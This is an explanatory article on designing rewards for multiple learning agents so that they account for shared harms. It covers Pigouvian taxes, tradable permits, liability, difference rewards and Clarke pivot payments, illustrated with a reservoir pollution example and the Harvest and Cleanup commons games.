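# Pricing externalities in multi-agent reward design: taxes, permits and liability for shared harms

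## Shared harms and why individual rewards ignore them

When several learning programs act in one environment, each can gain from actions that harm others. Economists call this an externality: an effect of one agent's action on others that the agent's own reward does not reflect. Factory smoke is the textbook case. The owner pays for coal and wages but not for washing the neighbours' sooty laundry, so the factory burns more coal than it would if the owner also paid for the washing. Multi-agent reward design, which means choosing the rewards from which a group of programs learns, has to deal with the same omission. The main remedies come from economists and lawyers, who have worked on the problem for much longer.

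Pigou's *The Economics of Welfare* (1920) gave the idea its modern form. Pigou separated the private net product of an investment, which goes to the investor, from the social net product, which counts the effects on everyone. The two differ when one person, in serving a paying customer, also "renders services or disservices" to outsiders, and nobody can bill the outsiders for the benefit or compensate them for the injury. One of his examples is a tenant farmer near the end of a lease, who takes so much out of the land that yields stay low for years afterwards. Another is the smoke of large towns, which "inflicts a heavy uncharged loss on the community" (quoted in Knowledge Problem's *Anatomy of Market Failure I*). Externalities can also benefit outsiders. Helbling (2010), in *What Are Externalities?*, gives the example of research whose results other firms use for free. In that case, the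 private incentive produces too little research instead of too much.

A shared harm is damage to a common environment that depends on the combined actions of several agents. It is harder to handle than smoke from a single factory because the harm from one agent's action may depend on what the others are doing at the time. The marginal damage is the extra harm caused by one more unit of the harmful action. Social welfare is the sum of all agents' private rewards minus the harm to everyone affected, including people who are not agents in the game. The planner is whoever sets the rewards, penalties or rules, and may be a human designer or a program that has learned to set taxes.

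### What a learning agent optimises

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called the agent, by trial and error. At each step the agent observes part of the environment's state and picks an action, and the environment returns a new state and a number, the reward. Over many trials the agent adjusts its policy (its rule for choosing actions) to collect more reward. Usually it maximises a discounted sum, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where γ is a little below 1, so later rewards count for less.

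With several agents, the state changes in response to all their actions together, and each agent receives its own reward. Other agents' actions therefore affect agent 1's training through agent 1's reward. But if agent 1 halves agent 2's reward, or poisons someone outside the game, the rewards agent 1 learns from stay the same unless the damage later affects agent 1.

A small example shows how much loss this can cause. Two agents discharge waste into a reservoir, in amounts x1 and x2. Agent 1's private benefit is 10·x1 − x1²/2 and agent 2's is 6·x2 − x2²/2. Agent 1's marginal benefit is therefore 10 − x1, which starts at 10 and falls to zero at x1 = 10. The damage falls entirely on third parties who use the water. It equals X²/4, where X = x1 + x2, so the marginal damage is X/2 and rises with total discharge.

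If nobody prices the damage, agent 1 increases its discharge as long as its marginal benefit, 10 − x1, is positive, and stops at 10. Agent 2 stops at 6 by the same reasoning. To maximise social welfare, each agent would have to stop where its marginal benefit equals the marginal damage:

10 − x1 = X/2 and 6 − x2 = X/2.

Adding the two equations gives 16 − X = X, so X = 8. The marginal damage is then 4, and the discharges are 6 and 2.

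| | Nothing priced | Social optimum |
|---|---|---|
| Discharge of agent 1 | 10 | 6 |
| Discharge of agent 2 | 6 | 2 |
| Private benefit of agent 1 | 50 | 42 |
| Private benefit of agent 2 | 18 | 10 |
| Damage to third parties | 64 | 16 |
| Marginal damage | 8 | 4 |
| Social welfare | 4 | 36 |

Without a price, the agents gain a benefit of 68 and do 64 in harm to the water users. The waste comes from the last few units of pollution, which bring the agents almost no benefit and do about 8 in harm each. The optimum still includes some pollution because the first units benefit the agents far more than they harm the water users.

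Making the polluters bear the damage themselves reduces the problem but does not remove it. Suppose the two agents split the damage equally. Each now stops where its marginal benefit equals half the marginal damage, total discharge comes to about 10.7, and welfare is about 32.4, which is much better than 4 but still short of 36. Half the harm each agent causes still falls on the other, and with a hundred agents sharing the damage equally, 99 per cent would fall on others. *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation* (Perolat, Beattie and colleagues, 2017) states the general condition that agents keep taking from a common resource as long as each one's share of the marginal social cost is below its marginal gain. An agent that understands this and holds back alone gives up its own harvest, still suffers from everyone else's, and does not save the resource.

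### Harvest and Cleanup

Perolat and colleagues tested this prediction with learning agents in a simulated commons game, where agents share a resource and degrade it by pursuing their own rewards. The game, now usually called Harvest, takes place on a grid with patches of apples. An agent earns a reward for each apple it collects. The probability that an apple regrows in an empty spot depends on how many apples remain within two squares: 0.1 per step if there are more than four, 0.05 if there are three or four, 0.01 if there are one or two, and zero if there are none. A stripped patch therefore stays bare until the episode ends, after 1,000 steps. Agents can also fire a "time-out beam" that removes another agent from play for 25 steps. Using the beam doesn't directly reward or penalise either agent.

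An agent alone on a small map learned to harvest sustainably and came close to the best possible route. This control suggests that an agent trained with deep Q-learning, a standard method, can give future rewards enough weight to leave apples on the tree.

Groups behaved quite differently. For roughly the first 900 episodes, the agents moved partly at random and the apples stayed plentiful. Then every agent got better at collecting, and the stock collapsed. At the low point, they gathered less than half as many apples per episode as they had when acting randomly, and about 500 steps into an episode there was nothing left to regrow.

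Summaries of the experiment sometimes omit its third phase. From around episode 1,500, the agents learned to shoot one another with the time-out beam, first when apples were scarce and later when they were plentiful. With fewer agents in play at any moment, the apples recovered, and the total harvest rose to slightly above its starting level. When the researchers disabled the beam, the learned behaviour was much less sustainable. In another run, they gave the beam to only one agent out of twelve. That agent took over a territory, kept the others out and harvested it sustainably while they stripped the rest of the map. Self-interested learners therefore do not always ruin a commons, but here they avoided ruin through a mixture of violence and enclosure, which produced large inequalities on maps with easily guarded regions. The outcome was also inefficient, because every agent in the late-training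 game did best by using the beam, while the group as a whole did best when seven agents refrained.

Group size matters too. *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas* (2025) found that a single agent got the best results in a version of Harvest. Groups of two to four still did well in all five training runs, but in the equilibria behind the collapse, agents quickly ate everything.

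The other standard game, Cleanup, requires some agents to do unprofitable work, rather than refrain from something profitable as in Harvest. *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas* (Hughes, Leibo and colleagues, 2018) describes a field of apples fed by an aquifer that slowly fills with waste. Apples grow more slowly as waste builds up, and past a saturation point they stop growing. Each episode starts just beyond that point. Agents can clear waste with a cleaning beam, but they earn rewards only by eating apples. An agent that cleans therefore loses time it could have spent picking apples, while everyone in the field benefits. In the paper's experiments, standard learning agents trained on their own rewards failed at both games.

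Results from different papers on "Harvest" or "Cleanup" are not directly comparable because the rules vary. Hughes and colleagues halved the top regrowth rate in Harvest to 0.05 and replaced the time-out with a fine that deducts 1 from the user's reward and 50 from the target's. Both games are still useful tests, since *OpenSocialJax* (2026) reports that current frontier language models show promise in open-ended versions of both but fully resolve neither.

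### When the harm arrives

In the reservoir example, damage depends only on today's discharge, so it would stop if both agents stopped discharging. Traffic jams and noise are roughly like this. *SocialJax* (Guo, Shi and colleagues, 2025), a suite of such games built for fast training, includes a very pure case in which eating an orange mushroom lowers every agent's reward by 0.2. Harm that stops when the action stops is the easiest for a planner to price, because the action and its damage occur together.

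Other harms accumulate. Greenhouse gases stay in the atmosphere after the emitter has shut down, and waste stays in the Cleanup aquifer until somebody removes it. *Improved Cooperation by Exploiting a Common Signal* (Danassis, Erden and Faltings, 2021) models a fishery in which each boat keeps its own catch, but this season's total catch lowers the stock. Next season's growth depends on the remaining stock, and a smaller stock makes every later hour of fishing less productive for all the boats. A fish caught today therefore causes losses in future seasons, and a planner who looks only at this season's rewards will underestimate the harm. The delay also makes learning harder for the agents. Hughes and colleagues stress that a learner must connect a profitable act now with a poor harvest much later, which is slow and unreliable to learn by trial and error.

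Other harms jump at a threshold. In Perolat and colleagues' version of Harvest, picking one of five neighbouring apples halves the local regrowth rate, from 0.1 to 0.05, and picking one of the remaining four changes nothing. Picking the last one destroys the patch for the rest of the episode. Near such a threshold, a planner can learn little from marginal damage about what the next unit will do, since the damage can be zero for one apple and enormous for another. In Guo and colleagues' open-field version, a single selfish agent was enough to hurt everybody's returns badly, typically by taking the last apple in a patch. A real harm can combine these features, as when a fishery's stock declines for years and then fails to recover.

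### Why not reward everyone with total welfare?

If agents ignore harm because it is missing from their rewards, the planner could reward every agent with all of social welfare. In theory, this works in the reservoir. Agent 1 would stop where 10 − x1 equals X/2, which is the condition for the optimum, and agent 2 would stop where its own corresponding condition holds.

The planner's total has to include losses to people outside the game. Most experiments use a common reward, the sum of what the agents in the game receive. That is adequate in Harvest, where the agents are also the victims. In the reservoir it would leave discharges at 10 and 6, because those levels maximize the agents' joint benefit. Somebody has to measure the water users' losses so that they can be included in the sum.

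Ownership is the more serious obstacle. A company that trains a whole fleet of agents can give them any reward it likes, but separate owners would each have to accept a loss. In the example, each owner is 8 units worse off at the optimum than before, and an owner who goes first loses more. If only agent 1 adopts total welfare as its reward, it cuts its discharge to about 4.7, partly to make room for agent 2, which still discharges 6. Agent 1's private benefit falls from 50 to about 35.8, while agent 2's owner loses nothing and has no reason to follow. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), a broad survey of the field, argues that changing agents' objectives is unlikely to help when private, self-interested actors develop the agents independently and the agents act freely. Hughes and colleagues add that the planner may not have access to the collective reward, for privacy reasons among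 others.

Even with a single owner, agents find it harder to learn from the group's total reward as the group grows, because luck in the other agents' rewards obscures the effect of their own behaviour. Suppose the reward of each of n agents varies by luck with a standard deviation of 1, independently of the rest. Their total then has a standard deviation of √n. In a group of a hundred, an agent trying to detect its effect on the total faces ten times the noise in its own reward, and needs about a hundred times as many trials to average it out. *Marginal-Contribution Policy Gradients under Filtered Feedback for Multi-Agent LLMs* (Ben-Gal and Tong, 2026) proves the corresponding result for teams of language models. A shared reward pushes each agent in the right direction on average, but adds noise from all the other agents to its updates. Ben-Gal and Tong also trained teams on school mathematics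 problems, comparing the shared reward with signals that subtract a baseline independent of the agent's own output. They found no difference in training with three agents, but with nine, teams using one of these signals learned faster and tolerated twice the learning rate.

Guo and colleagues varied the weight each agent gave to other agents' rewards, from none (a ratio of 0) to as much as its own (a ratio of 1, the common reward). Their results show both the strength and the limits of a common reward.

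| Average return | Own reward only | Ratio 0.5 | Common reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harvest, open field | 67 | 283 | 420 |
| Cleanup | 0 | 1,780 | 970 |

Full sharing was best in open-field Harvest. In Cleanup it did far better than selfishness but earned little more than half as much as half-sharing. Guo and colleagues suggest that keeping some individual incentive helps agents work out which of their actions earned reward. A common reward also permits the lazy agent problem, where one agent idles and is rewarded for the others' work. The Cleanup result is consistent with both explanations but doesn't prove them, and the Harvest result suggests that noise in the shared reward isn't decisive in every game. Agents with different owners, though, can share rewards to any degree only if something makes the owners accept it.

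### Three instruments

The alternative is to keep each agent's individual reward and adjust it from outside to account for the harm. Economists and legal scholars have developed three main ways to do this.

The oldest remedy is a tax on the harm. As Helbling recounts, Pigou proposed in 1920 that governments tax polluters by an amount equivalent to the harm they do to others. A Pigouvian penalty is a charge on each unit of the harmful action, equal to its marginal damage at the social optimum. For the reservoir, that is 4 per unit, rather than the 8 a planner would measure today with the water at its dirtiest. Ng, Yang-Zhao and Cadogan-Cowper (2025) write in *The Problem of Social Cost in Multi-Agent General Reinforcement Learning* that the scheme requires an authority with enough information to set the price quite accurately and the power to collect it.

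Coase (1960), in *The Problem of Social Cost*, disputed that tradition and opened the way to a different approach, in which the parties to a harm can bargain. The reservoir's users would gain 48 from a move to the optimum and the two owners would lose 16 between them, so they could reach a deal if the users can organise, the rights to the water are clear and nobody is hiding relevant facts. Those conditions are hard to meet with thousands of users. The Canadian economist John Dales, in *Pollution, Property and Prices* (1968), proposed a more practical arrangement in which the government fixes the total discharge and lets polluters buy and sell rights to shares of it. The fixed total is a cap, a transferable right to one unit under it is a permit, and a share that the holder cannot sell is a quota. Trading finds the price without a well-informed authority, as Ng and colleagues emphasise, but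 somebody still has to choose the cap, which should be 8 in the reservoir, and check that the agents keep to it.

Liability makes somebody pay after harm has occurred. On his first page, Coase lists making the factory owner liable for the damage as one of the conclusions economists had drawn from Pigou's analysis. Guido Calabresi's *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) and later Steven Shavell's work did much to establish the economics of accident law, which studies how the prospect of paying changes what people do beforehand. Under strict liability, whoever caused a harm pays for it, however careful they were, while under negligence they pay only if they fell below a set standard of care. The planner need not forecast the damage to apply strict liability, but a court has to establish afterwards how large it was and who caused it. With two dischargers and one reservoir, the court would have to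 decide how much of the 64 to attribute to each.

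## Measuring the harm one agent adds

A court could split the reservoir's damage of 64 in proportion to discharge, 40 to agent 1 and 24 to agent 2, but these shares don't measure how much harm each agent added. Without agent 1, total discharge would have been 6 and the damage 9, so agent 1 added 55. Without agent 2, the damage would have been 25, so agent 2 added 39. These figures sum to 94, more than the actual damage, because each extra unit of discharge does more damage than the one before, and each calculation treats the removed agent's units as the last ones.

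A planner who charges agents individually for harm needs a number like 55 or 39. The harm agent i adds is a counterfactual quantity, equal to the welfare everyone else would have had if i had taken some baseline action, minus the welfare they actually have. "Everyone else" includes the water users but not agent i, whose own reward already enters its decisions. To compute the number, the planner has to choose a baseline action for i and decide what to assume about the other agents.

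### The agent's own baseline

The planner could compare agent 1's discharge with zero, a default amount, the socially optimal amount, or the amount agent 1 discharged before it faced any charge. The table shows the resulting charges when agent 2 keeps discharging 6.

| Baseline for agent 1 | Charge if it discharges 10 | Charge if it cuts to 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Absent (0 units) | 55 | 27 |
| A default of 4 units | 39 | 11 |
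| Its socially optimal 6 units | 28 | 0 |
| Its unpriced 10 units | 0 | −28 |

The bills differ greatly, and in the bottom row the planner pays agent 1 to cut back. But in every row the cut is worth 28 to agent 1, against a loss of 8 in private benefit. The baseline subtracts a constant, so it can't change which action is best. It does determine who ends up with the money, and probably whether an owner would agree to the scheme.

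This holds only if the agent can't influence its own baseline. If the planner uses each year's discharge as the next year's baseline, Agent 1 can pollute more this year and collect a larger payment for stopping later.

### Difference rewards

Wolpert and Tumer (2011), in *Collective Intelligence, Data Routing and Braess' Paradox*, built this comparison directly into the rewards of learning agents. Each agent receives group welfare with its action, minus group welfare with that action replaced by a fixed default:

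difference reward of i = W(everyone's actions) − W(the same actions, with i's set to the default).

They used zero as the default and named the result "wonderful life utility", after the Frank Capra film in which a man sees what the world would be like if he had never lived. At the reservoir's optimum, welfare is 36. It would be 9 without agent 1's discharge and 33 without agent 2's, so the difference rewards are 27 and 3. The planner gets the same numbers by letting each agent keep its private benefit and charging it for the damage it adds, which gives 42 − 15 = 27 for agent 1 and 10 − 7 = 3 for agent 2.

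The proof that a difference reward aligns an agent with the group takes two lines. The subtracted term doesn't contain the agent's action, so any change in that action moves the agent's reward and group welfare by the same amount. Rewarding every agent with total welfare has the same property, but in a difference reward much of the random variation from other agents appears in both terms and cancels. This matters in large groups, such as the 168 agents in one simulation in *An Introduction to Collective Intelligence*, an earlier account of the method. The noise also depends on the default that replaces the agent's action in the subtracted term. *Collectives for the Optimal Combination of Imperfect Objects* recommends the agent's average action, which under mild approximations makes the signal easiest to learn from.

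Wolpert and Tumer tried the method on routers in a simulated data network. When every router sent its packets down the path with the lowest cost for those packets, the cost per packet was up to 32 per cent higher than with routers trained on approximate difference rewards, even though the trained routers had less information about traffic.

A road example in the same paper illustrates the mechanism. Six drivers can choose between two routes. Each route has one road that costs each driver 10 times the number of cars on it, and another that costs 50 plus the number of cars. The drivers split evenly, and each has a cost of 83. A shortcut is then built between the routes, at a cost to each user of 10 plus the number of cars on it. In the new equilibrium, two drivers take each of the old routes, two take the shortcut, and each driver's cost rises to 92. If one shortcut driver went back to an old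 route, that driver's cost would be 93, but the other five would save a total of 29. With the old route as the default, a difference reward adds that 29 to the driver's own cost of taking the shortcut, which makes the old route the better choice.

### The Clarke pivot payment

Auction theorists reached a similar charge from a different problem, in which the planner doesn't know what the agents want and has to ask. The agents report how much they value each possible outcome, and the planner picks the outcome with the highest reported total. Under the Clarke pivot rule, each agent then pays the best total the others could have reached without it, minus what the others get now. Ng and colleagues write this as

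p_i = max_b Σ_{j≠i} v_j(b) − Σ_{j≠i} v_j(a*),

where v_j(b) is agent j's value for outcome b and a* is the outcome the planner picked. If two bidders value a painting at 100 and 90, the first one wins and pays 90, because that is what the other bidder would have gained in its absence.

The "max" in the formula makes this number differ from the difference reward's charge. The planner works out the best the others could have done without agent i, rather than just deleting agent i from the existing outcome. *Strategic Calibration in LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) draws the same distinction for platforms that choose among language-model agents.

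In the reservoir, if agent 1 were absent, the best discharge for agent 2 would be 4 rather than 2, and the rest of the world would have a welfare of 12. With agent 1 present, agent 2 gains 10 and the water users lose 16, so the rest of the world has a welfare of −6. Agent 1's pivot payment is the difference, 18. This is 3 more than the 15 above, and the extra comes from agent 2 cutting its discharge from 4 to 2. Agent 2's payment is 7⅓ rather than 7 because agent 1 would discharge slightly more if agent 2 were absent.

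The payment also makes truthful reporting agent 1's best choice, because its private benefit minus its payment equals total welfare minus 12, and it can't affect the 12. Suppose it exaggerates by reporting a marginal benefit of 14 − x1 instead of 10 − x1. The planner then allots it 9 units and agent 2 gets 1. Agent 1's benefit rises from 42 to 49.5, but its payment rises from 18 to 31.5, so its net benefit falls from 24 to 18.

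Someone still has to report the damage. Ng and colleagues suggest representing a common resource as an agent that takes no actions and whose reward depends on how much the others consume. This adds the water users' losses to the sum, but if the users take part on the same terms as everyone else, the pivot rule charges them for clean water. The two dischargers lose 16 in benefit when the water is kept clean, so the users owe 16, even though they are the victims of the pollution. Ng and colleagues find the same odd result with a sale, where the owner of a good has to pay to keep it. The pivot rule ignores who had a right to what, so a planner who thinks the users are entitled to clean water has to adjust the payments.

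### Why the charges don't add up to the damage

The Pigouvian penalty of 4 per unit gives a third set of bills for the same behaviour.

| Charges at the optimum | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat penalty of 4 per unit | 24 | 8 | 32 |
| Clarke pivot payment | 18 | 7⅓ | 25⅓ |
| Harm added, other agent held fixed | 15 | 7 | 22 |

None of the totals matches the actual damage of 16, and they don't have to. An agent choosing its discharge compares the benefit of one more unit with the increase in its charge, and at the optimum that increase is 4 in every row. The methods differ in what they charge for the earlier units. The flat penalty charges 4 for agent 1's first unit, although that unit does little more than 1 in damage when only agent 2's 2 units are in the water. The charge for harm added prices each unit at the damage it does on top of the other agent's discharge, but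 it charges both agents as if each had arrived last. If every unit did the same damage regardless of the total, all three methods would collect exactly the damage.

They differ more in what the planner has to know. The planner needs to know the optimum, and therefore both agents' benefits, to set the flat penalty at 4 in advance. It needs only the damage function and a reading of each agent's discharge to charge each agent for the harm it adds. The agents can then find the optimum themselves. If they start from 10 and 6 and each makes its best response to the other, they move towards 6 and 2, where neither gains by changing. The pivot payment requires the damage function, reports from the agents, and the power to hold every agent to the discharge the planner picks.

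### A definition with the wrong sign

Hua, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Optimal "Pigovian Tax" in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, a preprint that became *LOPT* (2025) at the NeurIPS conference, carry the idea over to Markov games, the standard model of several learners in a changing environment. They define agent i's externality as

E_i = Q*(s, a*) − Q(s, a*₋ᵢ, a_i),

where Q is the discounted sum of all agents' rewards starting from state s, a* is the best joint action, and a*₋ᵢ means that everyone except i plays their part in it. The baseline here is the agent's socially optimal action, and the others are also behaving optimally. With the water users' losses included in Q, suppose agent 2 stays at 2 while agent 1 discharges 10. Welfare drops from 36 to 24, and the externality is 12.

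The preprint's next two equations add this amount to the agent's reward, which can't be intentional. Since a* is the best joint action, E_i is never negative, so the printed equations would never tax any agent and would reward agents for deviating. Agent 1 would receive 50 + 12 = 62 for discharging 10 and only 42 for behaving well. The rest of the paper needs the opposite sign. Its worked example is a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting although both would do better if both cooperated, and the text states that cooperating becomes the dominant choice after the tax. The proof in the appendix sets the tax rate at the externality divided by the agent's reward and then deducts the tax. The plus sign looks like a slip in the notation. It doesn't affect the experiments, because in them a planner program learns tax and allowance rates by maximising the agents'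 total reward.

Changing the plus to a minus isn't quite enough, though. Q includes agent i's own reward, so an agent that receives r_i − E_i counts its own gain twice. In the reservoir, with agent 2 at 2, agent 1 would stop at 7.6 units instead of 6. In a prisoner's dilemma it can be worse. Take the common textbook payoffs of 3 each for mutual cooperation, 5 for a lone defector and 0 for the victim. Defection lowers the total from 6 to 5, so the externality by this definition is 1, and a defector who pays it keeps 4, which still beats 3. The victim, however, lost 3. If the defector pays that, it keeps 2 and does better to cooperate. A tax therefore has to subtract the loss to others alone:

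taxed reward of i = r_i − (others' welfare when i acts optimally − others' welfare given what i does).

### Harm that arrives later

Suppose a unit of waste does 4 in damage this year and 3 next year, and the planner counts next year's losses at 90 per cent of their value. The unit adds 4 + 0.9 × 3 = 6.7 in harm. To charge for all of it when the agent acts, the planner must forecast the later loss. If the planner waits until the loss occurs, the delay makes it harder for the agent to learn from the charge. The forecast must also account for how other agents react, since if one boat leaves a fish in the water today, another may catch it tomorrow.

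Wolpert and Tumer avoid forecasting by taking the record of what happened and setting everything the action influenced, now and later, to a fixed value, even if such a history could not have occurred. The planner needs the record, the welfare function and a list of what the action influenced, which they call its effect set. In their network, they used a rough list that ignored how other routers would respond. Even a rough list may not work in a fishery, because one season's catch affects all the later seasons. Fixing those seasons would erase most of the record, and the difference reward would again be total welfare minus a constant, with the same noise as total welfare.

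The auction-theory approach replaces each agent's value for an outcome with its expected long-run return. *Pessimism meets VCG* (2022) defines the pivot payment as the highest expected return the other agents could get over the whole episode if the planner served only them, minus their expected return under the policy it actually chose. Ng and colleagues instead compute a new payment at every step, ignoring the agent's preferences for that step only and counting them again from the next. The two counterfactuals differ in how long the agent is left out. Taking a fishing boat off the water for one season harms or benefits the stock's other users much less than taking it off permanently.

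Either way, the planner has to estimate a return that nobody observes. It can simulate the alternative with a model of the environment, or train a value function, a program that predicts long-run return from the current state. *Learning Dynamic Mechanisms in Unknown Environments* (2022) proves that an algorithm can learn pivot payments from repeated interaction, with no prior knowledge of the environment, when a seller allocates scarce resources and the dynamics have a simple linear form. Outside such settings, errors are a serious worry because the charge is often a small difference between two large numbers. Agent 2's difference reward of 3 is 36 minus 33. If a value function estimates each return with an independent error of 5 per cent, the typical error in the difference is about 2.4. According to Hua and colleagues' slides for *LOPT*, the planner can't obtain the optimal Pigouvian reward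 directly and has to approximate it.

Replaying the alternative is better where it's possible. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *The Trace Is the State*, studied teams of language models that communicate only through text. If the log contains everything that affects what happens next, one can return to any point, swap a single message and run the team to the end. On a two-agent team, with one agent writing a plan and the other the solution, they ranked alternative messages by averaging four such replays. This ranking had a correlation of 0.69 with a reference built from sixteen replays, close to the 0.73 correlation between two such references. A value function trained on the same data reached 0.29. Replays are no longer guaranteed to be valid if the log omits any relevant fact, and a real reservoir or fishery can't be reset.

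Chen and colleagues also found a problem with using absence as the baseline. Deleting an agent's message gives the agents downstream an input they would rarely see in normal operation, and their response to it distorts the comparison, however much data one collects. The distortion is the same for every message the agent could have sent, so it doesn't change the ranking of that agent's options, much like the constants in the reservoir table. But it differs from agent to agent, which makes it harder for a planner to tell which of two agents did more harm.

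### Side effects and considerate rewards

AI safety researchers have a related tool, the side-effect penalty, which discourages an agent from changing its surroundings in ways its task didn't call for. Only some of these changes harm others. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects by Considering Others* (Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2021) quotes Amodei and colleagues on this point: "If everyone likes a side effect, there's no need to avoid it." Several of these penalties measure how an agent's actions affect its own future abilities, so they are a poor guide to how those actions affect someone with different needs.

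Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues show this in a simulated kitchen where an agent cooks with peanuts and the next cook has an allergy. With no penalty, the agent leaves the mess and the next cook can't work. An agent that accounts only for its own future tasks takes one extra step to clean, which is enough for its own needs, but the next cook still can't work. An agent whose reward includes the next cook's expected return takes two extra steps and disinfects.

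They develop this "considerate" reward further in *Be Considerate* (2022). When the agent finishes, it receives an extra payment based on the return others can expect from the state it leaves behind:

reward = α₁ × own reward + α₂ × others' expected future return.

With one other agent, both weights at 1 and no discounting, this objective is total welfare and gives the same incentive as a charge for harm added. With other weights, the incentives differ. In a crafting game, a small α₂ made the agent return a shared key before leaving, which barely reduced its own reward and let the next agent do its job. A large α₂ made it haul materials for the next agent, and the average reward of the two fell. A harm charge has no weight to set, because each loss of 1 to another agent lowers the agent's reward by exactly 1.

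One variant of the considerate reward gives no credit for improvements and penalises only declines from the initial state. With this baseline, the agent is penalised when milk spoils, even if the milk would have spoiled without it. The agent therefore gains by interfering to prevent the spoilage. Measuring against what would happen in the agent's absence avoids this, because the milk would spoil then too.

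Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues deliberately used only one learning agent. The other agents follow fixed policies and act only after it has finished, so the experiments don't show what happens when all the agents learn at once. The planner also needs to know what the other agents value, or at least what they might value and how probable each possibility is, and the 2021 paper leaves open where that knowledge would come from.

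### When either agent alone would be enough

Two agents each dump a drum of poison into a well. Each agent saves 5 by dumping, and either drum alone is enough to make the well useless, a loss of 60 to its users. If only one agent had dumped, the users would still have lost 60. Measured this way, the harm each agent added is zero, so neither pays anything for ruining the well.

*Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (Li, Tian and colleagues, 2026) uses the same arithmetic to stop free-riding. One language model writes the reasoning and another gives the answer. If the answer would have scored the same without the reasoning, the first model gets zero credit. This rule is sensible for crediting success, but when several agents cause a harm and removing any one of them would leave it unchanged, the rule holds none of them responsible.

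The example also shows a limit of the alignment proof. Wolpert and Tumer write that there can be "no tragedy of the commons" when each agent's reward rises and falls with group welfare, but the proof covers only changes by one agent at a time. Welfare is 10 − 60 = −50 when both agents dump, 5 − 60 = −55 if one stops, and 0 if both stop. Two agents on difference rewards can therefore both keep dumping, with welfare at −50. Choosing a different baseline for the agent's own action won't change this, because it only adds a constant to the reward and doesn't alter what either agent would gain by stopping.

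Changing the assumption about the other agent does help. Hua and colleagues' definition assumes the others behave optimally, and if the other agent doesn't dump, a drum does 60 in harm. If the planner charges each agent 60 for dumping, neither will dump, whatever the other does. A flat Pigouvian penalty works for the same reason, since the planner sets it at the damage the first drum would do to a clean well. But the planner now has to know what optimal behaviour is, and if both agents dump anyway, it collects 120 for a loss of 60. Charges based on the Shapley value, which averages an agent's marginal contribution over all orders of joining, would be 30 each.

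## Penalties equal to the harm caused

The flat charge that keeps both agents from poisoning the well is a Pigouvian penalty, and the reservoir shows how to work out its level. Let bᵢ(xᵢ) be agent i's private benefit, D(X) the damage from total discharge X, and t the charge per unit. Agent i now maximises bᵢ(xᵢ) − t·xᵢ, so it stops where its marginal benefit bᵢ′(xᵢ) equals t. At the optimum that marginal benefit has to equal the marginal damage, D′(X), so the planner sets

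t = D′(X*),

where X* is the optimal total. In the reservoir this gives the charge of 4 per unit, which moves the agents to their optimal 6 and 2.

The owners will dislike the penalties because they keep less. Agent 1 gets a benefit of 42 and pays 24, so it keeps 18 instead of 50. Agent 2 keeps 2 instead of 18. The 32 they pay in total is a transfer, so it doesn't reduce social welfare, and the planner can refund it as long as no agent's refund depends on its own discharge.

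### What has to be true

A penalty equal to the harm caused can fail at any of four steps. The planner has to measure each agent's discharge, know the marginal damage at an optimum nobody has observed yet, rely on the agents to respond to the penalty, and collect the money.

Measurement fails when the planner can see the damage but not who caused it, as when fertiliser washes off many farms into one lake. The planner can charge for something visible instead, such as fertiliser purchases, but then a farmer who keeps the fertiliser out of the water pays as much as one who doesn't. Better technology sometimes removes the problem. *Evolutionary Implementation and Congestion Pricing* (Sandholm, 2002) describes how, in 1975, Singapore began charging drivers to enter the city centre, with police checking window stickers. In 1998 it switched to gantries that deduct the toll electronically from passing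 cars and can vary it with traffic. The target error rate was below 1 in 100,000.

Knowing the marginal damage at the optimum is harder, because the optimum depends on the agents' benefits, which the planner usually can't see. Small errors in the charge lose little welfare, though. In the reservoir, a charge of 3 or 5 gives welfare of 34, and a charge of 2 or 6 gives 28, which is three quarters of the possible gain. If the planner instead charges 8, today's marginal damage, agent 2 stops discharging, agent 1 cuts its discharge to 2 units, and welfare is 17.

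The agents also have to respond to the charge. A program trained on rewards that include it treats a charge of 4 like any other loss of 4. But if the owner pays the charge separately and leaves it out of the training rewards, the program keeps discharging 10 units. The owner still has a reason to retrain it, since cutting the discharge to 6 units saves 16 in charges and gives up only 8 in benefit.

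Finally, a charge gives agents a reason to conceal their discharge. If the planner detects a random half of all discharge, the expected charge per unit falls from 4 to 2 and the agents discharge 8 and 4. Doubling the charge on detected units restores the incentive in theory, but it also doubles what an agent saves by concealing a unit, and it fails against an owner who can't pay. Enforcement is much harder when the agents belong to other people than when the designer writes the reward function and can simply subtract the charge.

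### Prices that follow behaviour

A planner who doesn't know the optimum can charge agents for the marginal damage they are doing now and let the price change as they adjust. Whether this leads to a good outcome depends on how they adjust. Sandholm studied this in a series of papers that model large populations whose members occasionally switch to actions with higher current payoffs, without calculating an equilibrium.

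In Sandholm (2004), *Negative Externalities and Evolutionary Implementation*, an agent that chooses action i receives Fᵢ(x) + θᵢ. Here x describes how many agents choose each action. The planner knows Fᵢ, the part of the payoff that depends on what everyone does, but not θᵢ, the agent's private liking for action i. The planner sets the price of action i at

Pᵢ(x) = −Σⱼ xⱼ · ∂Fⱼ/∂xᵢ,

where xⱼ is the number of agents choosing action j and the derivative is the effect on each of them when one more agent chooses i. A driver whose presence delays 300 others by two seconds each pays for 600 seconds of delay.

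With this price, an agent's gain from switching actions equals the resulting change in everyone's total payoff, so the total rises whenever agents move towards actions that pay better. (Game theorists call a game with such a common quantity a potential game.) If the total of the F part is concave, it has no local maxima below the global one, and the population reaches the optimum from any starting point. Sandholm proves this for a broad class of adjustment processes, whose main requirement is that, on average, each action's growth is positively correlated with its payoff. He also shows that the concavity condition holds in models of road traffic, computer networks and pollution. If agents also harm outsiders, such as the reservoir's water users, the planner adds the outsiders' marginal loss to the price, and the combined total must then be concave.

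So the planner doesn't need to know the agents' preferences, but still needs the harm function and a running count of how many agents take each action. In the road model, a planner who has watched traffic settle can even fix the tolls at their current levels, and Sandholm shows that drivers will still return to the efficient pattern after a disturbance.

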